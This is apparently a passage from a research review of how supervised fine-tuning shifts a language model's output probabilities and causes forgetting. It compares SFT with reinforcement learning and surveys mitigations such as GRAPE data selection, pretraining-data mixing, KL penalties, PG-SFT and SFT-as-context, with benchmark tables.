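The source and style of the responses are easier to vary without changing the amount of training. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's responses and left the instructions unchanged. After full fine-tuning on the shortened version, Llama 2 7B scored 3.16 for factual accuracy, compared with 2.32 after fine-tuning on the original. Both runs used the same learning rate and the same number of examples, epochs and steps. Long training responses seem to have led the model to keep writing after it ran out of facts.

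The repetition study also compared training on correct solutions with training on incorrect ones from the same teacher model. After 16 epochs, Olmo3 7B scored 37.3% on the 2024 AIME with the correct solutions and 40.0% with the incorrect ones. The incorrect solutions probably came from harder problems, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What changed with it | Measure of shift |
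|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Number of examples | Update steps | Token probabilities and ranks |
| Harada and colleagues | Number of examples | Probably update steps | Position on a t-SNE map |
| Zhu and colleagues | Number of epochs | Update steps | Calibration |
| Ye, Yang and colleagues | Number of examples | Update steps | KL divergence at one token |
| *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling* | Number of examples, with steps fixed | Repeats per example, diversity | MMLU accuracy |

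None of these studies both fully isolates the number of distinct examples and measures how far the model's probabilities moved. The repetition study comes closest, because it used one learning rate for all of a model's runs and drew every training set from the same collection. But a random sample of 200 examples covers fewer subjects than one of 51,200. A follow-up could give every training set the same mix of subjects, keep the number of training steps fixed, and compute the KL divergence from the base model on the same prompts each time, including prompts unrelated to the training data.

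## When does the shift cost the model knowledge or ability, and what reduces it?

Tuning has to shift a base model's probabilities, or the model would keep continuing prompts instead of answering them. The shift does harm when it causes *forgetting*, a loss of performance on tasks that the model could do before. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tuned three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. After tuning, a model might reply to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate figure. The models recognized 98.8% of the requests that had nothing to do with food before tuning, but only 22.6% afterwards.

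These models had learned one format and applied it to everything, without losing their knowledge of what food is. A benchmark score can fall because a model overuses a format in this way or because it has lost a fact or a skill, and most studies of forgetting report only the score.

### Does a larger shift mean more forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on whether the model succeeded. Gentle training settings cause less forgetting but teach less, so the researchers trained dozens of versions and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. For the language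 models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval.

Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the other scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial forgetting. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in the other scores.

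Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict the forgetting regardless of the method used. The best was the KL divergence of the starting model from the tuned model, $D(p \,\|\, q)$, on prompts from the new task. Needing only these prompts is convenient because nobody can test a language model on everything it could do before.

For this relationship, a fitted curve accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network ($R^2$ = 0.96, the headline figure) and 71% in the researchers' language models ($R^2$ = 0.71). The researchers used the small network because they could train it to completion many times. It first learned to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, and then to tell even digits from odd ones. The researchers then measured how well it still recognized clothing.

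Other measures did worse in the image network. $R^2$ was 0.93 for the opposite direction of KL divergence, 0.80 for total variation distance, between 0.34 and 0.58 for changes in the weights, and at most 0.55 for changes in the network's internal activity. The low values for the last two support the earlier doubts about using weights or hidden states to measure how far a model has shifted.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found some causal evidence in the image network. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4, so the training data could be labeled in many equally correct ways. They worked out which correct labels would move the network least and used those for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. So, at least in this small network, SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and how much it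 causes depends largely on which correct answers it teaches.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting on tasks the models hadn't been trained on, including mathematics and safety tests. The table shows their two smallest models. Each cell gives the KL divergence from the starting model, then the average drop on the other tasks in percentage points.

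| Model and new task | SFT on its own correct responses | SFT on a 70B model's responses | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
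| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

The correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. In every row, reinforcement learning caused the least divergence and the least forgetting. But in four of the six rows, the SFT model that diverged more forgot less. Divergence is an even poorer guide to forgetting when comparing different rows. Llama diverged by 70.6 during reinforcement learning on Countdown and lost nothing, while Qwen diverged by only 3.0 during SFT on its own MMLU responses and lost 14 points.

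Measurement probably explains some of this. The Countdown figures are so much larger that they may partly reflect longer responses, and Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 prompts. Still, if divergence determined forgetting as closely as it did in the image network, it should have ranked two SFT models trained on the same task more reliably. A very small divergence seems to be a good sign, but when the divergence is large, its size is a poor guide to how much the model has lost.

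Both studies also started with models that were already assistants, so they measured the distance from an instruction-tuned model. They don't directly show what a base model loses when it first becomes an assistant.

### Why reinforcement learning stays closer

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, called *on-policy data*, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The model can learn a response this way only if it already produces it sometimes, which keeps the trained model fairly close to the starting model.

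Suppose a model that is asked for 2 + 2 replies "4" with probability 0.30, "four" with 0.15, "The answer is 4" with 0.05, and something wrong with 0.50. The smallest change that makes it always right is to drop the wrong answers and scale up the rest. If $P$ is the total probability of the correct answers, then for each correct answer

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{P}, \qquad D(q \,\|\, p) = -\ln P$$

The three correct answers now have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If SFT instead teaches the model to reply "The answer is 4" every time, the divergence is ln 20, or 3.00 nats. Both models always answer correctly, but the second model's divergence is more than four times as large because it was also trained to use one particular wording.

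Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct model nearest to the starting model, under simplifying assumptions that real networks don't strictly meet. Nearest here means having the smallest $D(q \,\|\, p)$. Their best predictor of forgetting was $D(p \,\|\, q)$, but in the image network the two predicted forgetting almost equally well.

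Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions and found that reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT came from using the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning also pushes down the probability of wrong answers, which SFT does not, but this did not explain the advantage. A method that rewarded the model's own correct answers and ignored its wrong ones retained about as much as full reinforcement learning, while one that pushed down wrong answers written by a different model behaved like SFT.

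They also rejected the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. Most of the weights had seemed unchanged only because the training software rounded small changes away. When the training used more precise numbers, the changes were no longer sparse, and performance was the same.

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of the reinforcement learning algorithm. Removing its KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler algorithm learned less but usually forgot about as little. In one of their larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on a 70B model's responses raised the MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the model's MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering its average on the other tasks.

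Some of that loss was probably due to format. The same model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning. Forgetting some facts would not by itself make a model lose every comparison, so the model had more likely begun to treat ordinary requests as number puzzles, much as the nutrition models treated everything as a meal.

On-policy data has to be recent. In the table, SFT on a model's own correct responses often caused severe forgetting, even though those responses are samples from the nearest always-correct distribution described above and training on them should be nearly harmless. Training probably overshot that distribution. Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and trained on the correct ones for two epochs, which may have made the model favor those particular wordings. A lower learning rate reduced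 the forgetting, but the model then scored lower on the new task, even with more epochs.

Generating new responses at the start of each epoch worked much better. Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B did about as well or better on the new task than after SFT on the 70B model's responses, and they forgot little or no more than after reinforcement learning. This takes less compute than generating responses at every step, but it still requires a way to check which responses are correct.

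Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. Chen and colleagues simulated training with bell curves, one for old behavior and one for the new task. When the model had a single curve to cover both, their stand-in for reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old behavior than their stand-in for SFT (0.70 against 0.64, where 1 would be a complete loss). When the model had a separate curve for each, SFT lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning kept the old curve largely intact. As they moved the new task further from the model's existing behavior, however, reinforcement learning also began to damage the old behavior.

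### Unfamiliar facts and favorite wordings

SFT can teach a model things it would never have produced by itself, but learning new facts this way can make it less accurate on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions. They sorted the facts by how reliably the model already knew them, then varied the share of unknown facts while keeping the dataset the same size. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could answer before.

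Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned most of the familiar facts but few of the unknown ones. Dropping the unknown facts from the data had a similar effect. The most useful examples were facts that the model knew but didn't always get right. Ye, Yang and colleagues' comparison of familiar and unfamiliar facts is consistent with these results.

A plausible explanation is that these examples teach the model to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer. If so, long responses from a much stronger model are a risky source of instruction data, because many of their details will be new to the model being trained. Adding more of these responses would make the problem worse, though adding data would not necessarily do so if the model already knew the material.

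Even training on familiar answers can cause errors if the teacher has a favorite way of wording them. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove this for a very simple model that replies to a prompt $x$ with one token $a$. Several tokens have the same meaning, and each token's score is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{score}(a, x) = \text{meaning}(x) + \text{wording}(a, x)$$

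Tokens with the same meaning share the first part of the score, and the second part is specific to each token. The model picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the right meaning leads by 1.0 on some prompt, but training has raised one wording of the wrong meaning by 1.5. The model then picks that wording and answers incorrectly.

A model can lose knowledge or ability even if every training example is correct. If the prompts for a new task share a feature, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) links that feature to the wording the teacher uses most. The model then becomes more likely to use that wording on old prompts with the same feature, even when the correct answer is the opposite. Reinforcement learning rewards all correct wordings equally, so a model that starts with no preference among them doesn't develop one.

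For this model, Liang, Jin and colleagues prove that SFT can introduce errors on both the old and new tasks, even though the model starts out perfect on both, and that reinforcement learning introduces none. The proof assumes, among other things, that the teacher's preference among wordings is stronger for one meaning than for the other. In simulations without sampling noise, the difference between the methods disappeared when the teacher had no favorite wording. The difference also fades in theory if SFT runs long enough in small steps.

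Some of this forgetting may be shallow, with the right answer still having the highest total probability. The model outputs the highest-scoring token, so if the right answer has a probability of 60% spread evenly over six wordings and the wrong one has 40% in a single wording, it gives the wrong answer. Adding up the probabilities for each meaning would recover the right one. Nobody has shown how often this happens in a full language model, which writes many tokens and isn't linear. But the result undermines the assumption that style and content are separate enough to train on style without changing content.

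### When more data helped

SFT may pull a model toward someone else's responses, but Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that training on more of them did less harm. They trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on about 15,000 problems, with one correct solution each, gave similar results in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks.

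That comparison was uneven because reinforcement learning had used eight solutions per problem, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the SFT dataset. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks. When they added about 98,000 incorrect solutions to match reinforcement learning's total, SFT did about as well or better. They suggest that many of the incorrect solutions still contained useful steps.

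In the smaller datasets, training on solutions from a version of the same model that had been through reinforcement learning gave better results on the other tasks than training on solutions from Qwen3 14B, a stronger model. A 70/30 mix of the two worked better than either alone. In the dataset of about 138,000 examples, a 90/10 mix beat reinforcement learning.

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include rarer ways of solving a problem. They used another model to label the methods in the solutions, and it identified 138. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often in other subjects. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because those models were also trained on more examples of everything else.

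Format probably affected these scores as well. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the base model scored 9.2%. It scored 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3 14B solution per problem, and 45.7% after reinforcement learning. Guessing would give about 10%, so the model that scored 1.1% must usually have failed to answer in the form the test required. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning in other subjects may come from giving more answers in a form that can be scored.

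The larger datasets in this study added more solutions to the same problems, many of them from a closely related model. Adding more examples from one narrow source is very different, and may have hurt performance on the held-out physical-field tasks. Hou and colleagues didn't measure KL divergence, so we don't know whether the larger datasets also shifted the model less.

### Choosing responses that fit the model

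Developers who can't use reinforcement learning can still choose training responses close to what the model would have written. GRAPE, which Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) describe in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, selects them from existing data, since many public datasets contain the same instructions with responses from different models. For each instruction, GRAPE computes the probability the base model gives each response and keeps the most probable one for ordinary SFT.

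Zhang and colleagues tested this on 350,400 instructions, each with at least two responses, from the data used to train Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The table shows average scores on tests of chat, reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming after one epoch of training.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable response (GRAPE) | 350,400 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
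| Random response | 350,400 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least probable response | 350,400 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| All responses to these instructions | 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| All available data | 1.58 million | 33.2 | 26.9 | 42.4 |

(The paper labels the third row "Highest", which presumably refers to perplexity.)

The first three rows use the same instructions, number of examples and number of epochs, and differ only in the responses. Training on the most probable responses scored 5 to 6 points higher than training on the least probable. Training on three times as many responses to the same instructions did worse than training on only the most probable third. These results also support Harada and colleagues' finding that low-perplexity data tends to work best, with fewer other differences between the datasets.

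It isn't clear that GRAPE works for the reason Zhang and colleagues give, that it protects what the model learned in pretraining. They report benchmark scores but not the size of the shift. The MMLU score, their most direct test of knowledge, was at most 1.4 points higher with GRAPE than with random responses, and the larger gains were mostly in chat, mathematics and programming. Probable responses may be easier to learn from. If the researchers didn't adjust the probabilities for length, GRAPE would also favor short responses.

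Training on a stronger model's responses doesn't always give better results. In a separate test on reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues compared the responses GRAPE chose with those from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in their pool. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 56.7 when trained on GRAPE's choices and 42.9 when trained on the 405B model's responses. GRAPE also helped when all the candidate responses came from one model, so its advantage doesn't depend on finding a better source.

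Training on responses very close to a model's own can also lower its scores. Base models did worse when Zhang and colleagues trained them on responses from an already tuned copy of the same model instead of the original dataset. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4, compared with 36.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, which fits with Hou and colleagues' finding that adding some solutions from another model improved the training mix. But Hou and colleagues also got good results with responses from a closely related model, perhaps because reinforcement learning had already made that model much better at the task.

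### Filling gaps with pretraining data

Instruction datasets cover some subjects heavily and others hardly at all. *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training* (Liang, Zheng et al., 2025) describes AITP, a method that looks for subjects that are common in the pretraining data but rare in the instruction data. It represents each text as a vector, reduces the vectors to two dimensions, and picks pretraining texts from areas with few instruction examples. Qwen2.5 72B Instruct then writes a question based on each text, scores the question, and answers those that score well. AITP adds the new examples to the original dataset.

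This raised the average score by 3.8 points for OLMo 7B, 1.1 for MAP-Neo 7B and 0.9 for Pythia 12B. OLMo still gained 2.1 points when Liang, Zheng and colleagues kept the dataset at its original size, so extra data wasn't the only reason for the improvement. Learning from a stronger model's writing wasn't enough either, because OLMo's average fell 0.6 points below the ordinary SFT model's when they replaced the original instruction data with rewritten pretraining text on similar subjects.

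The method worked best when the rewritten examples amounted to less than 10% of the original dataset, and scores fell as the researchers added more. They suspect that the rewritten examples are of lower quality, so a few help by adding new subjects, but many lower the quality of the whole dataset.

The averages can mislead, because four of their eleven scores are versions of the same benchmark, IFEval. Nearly half of OLMo's total gain came from two multiple-choice science tests. On one of them, GPQA, its score rose from 17.7% to 24.8%, which is not evidence of any knowledge of science, because guessing among four options gives 25%. MAP-Neo also lost 6.1 points on HumanEval and 3.9 on HellaSwag. AITP brings the subjects of the instruction data closer to those of pretraining, but the researchers didn't test whether the tuned model stays closer to its base model.

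Developers can also mix unmodified pretraining text into later training, so that the model keeps training on ordinary next-token prediction while it learns the new task. Ouyang and colleagues did this during InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. It greatly reduced the model's drops in performance on public benchmarks and worked better than a stronger KL penalty. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* later reported that such mixing can also improve performance on the new task.

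### Penalizing the shift

A more direct remedy is to add the KL divergence to the training loss. At each token, the loss is then

$$-\log q(y_t) + \lambda\, D(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $p$ is the starting model's distribution, $q$ is the tuned model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This amounts to training toward a blend of the example and the starting model. If the starting model gives the example's token a probability of 0.2, ordinary SFT pushes it toward 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is halfway between, at 0.6.

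In *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 4B on 1,000 records of a software agent at work, then gave it similar software tasks and three other tests. A question counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Training | KL divergence per token | Software tasks (of 89) | Science, GPQA (of 198) | Tool use (of 200) | Coding (of 120) |
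|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 |
| SFT | 0.0732 | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 0.0431 | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 |
| Proximal SFT | 0.0026 | 53 | 142 | 112 | 63 |
| PG-SFT | 0.0080 | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 |
| Fixed blend | 0.0057 | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 |

The KL penalty cut the shift from 0.0732 to 0.0431, but the model retained no more of its abilities overall than with plain SFT. It did slightly better on tool use and slightly worse on science and coding. Li and colleagues conclude that staying closer to the starting model is not enough to preserve its abilities.

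Their own results suggest that a stronger penalty preserves more but also prevents the model from learning. The last row comes from a control experiment in which every target weighted the example at 35% and the starting model's prediction at 65%, equivalent to a KL penalty with $\lambda$ of about 1.9. That model beat plain SFT on all three other tests but solved fewer software tasks than before training. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the main comparison with Qwen3 4B Thinking and 5,000 records. Compared with plain SFT, the penalty cut the shift from 0.2454 to 0.1105 and raised the tool-use score from 48 to 83, but the number of software tasks solved fell from 31 to 16, below the 18 the model had solved before training. Proximal SFT, which limits how much each update can raise a token's probability, also left both models slightly worse at the software tasks.

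PG-SFT, the researchers' own method, varies the strength of the training from one turn of the record to the next. It gives the starting model a hint about the agent's next action and measures how much the hint raises the probability of the tokens in that turn. For example, if a turn had only one token and the hint raised its probability from 0.4 to 0.7, closing half of the gap to 1, the training target would be an equal mix of the example and the starting model's prediction. If the hint doesn't help, the turn's wording is probably a quirk of the agent that wrote it, and PG-SFT barely changes the model.

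On Qwen3.5, PG-SFT solved as many software tasks as plain SFT, and its other scores stayed within one question of their starting values. On the other model, PG-SFT solved 27 software tasks, compared with 31 for SFT, but it scored 110 on tool use, while SFT fell to 48. The fixed blend had nearly the same average divergence as PG-SFT but did worse on software and science, so it seems to matter which tokens change as well as how much they change on average.

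This evidence is promising but limited, because Li and colleagues made only a few training runs with two small, related models and one kind of task. The fixed blend's coding score of 72, well above the starting model's 60, also suggests that differences of several questions can be due to chance. The researchers say they can't establish a causal link between shift and retention.

### Keeping the original model

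Another option is to accept the tuned model's forgetting and use the original model for the final answer. In SFT-as-context, which Tang and colleagues propose, the tuned model answers the request first. The original model then receives the request, this answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The method requires no retraining, so it works with models that other people have already tuned.

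Tang and colleagues tested eight pairs of models in mathematics, eight in coding and three in nutrition. The table shows some of the average scores, in percent.

| Test | Original model | Tuned model | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics pairs | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval, mathematics pairs | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, coding pairs | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Questions in a conversation, coding pairs | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
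| Recognizing requests not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |
| Answering about meals in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

Across all the tests, the method kept 92.0% of the gains from tuning and recovered 94.2% of the difference in general ability between the original and tuned models. It also helped with requests that needed both the tuned skill and general ability. In one case, the solution to a mathematics problem had to be in lowercase. The tuned model solved the problem but used a capital letter, which the original model corrected without changing the solution.

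On AIME, the original model mostly has to recognize and pass on a solution that it could rarely have found alone, so it doesn't become better at mathematics this way. Giving a model a tuned model's answers can help even when the two are unrelated. When Gemini 3.5 Flash received answers from a tuned Qwen3 4B, its average error on nutrition questions fell from 17.44 to 14.08, lower than either model's error alone.

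The drawback is that every request needs two responses, one after the other, and the developer has to keep both models running. The original model also has to follow instructions well enough to use the answer it receives. The 7B mathematics models in the study, for example, all came from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which often returned only the final result and left out wording or sections that the user had asked for. The 32B original did this far less often. A true base model would probably need a prompt like URIAL's to use the answer at all.
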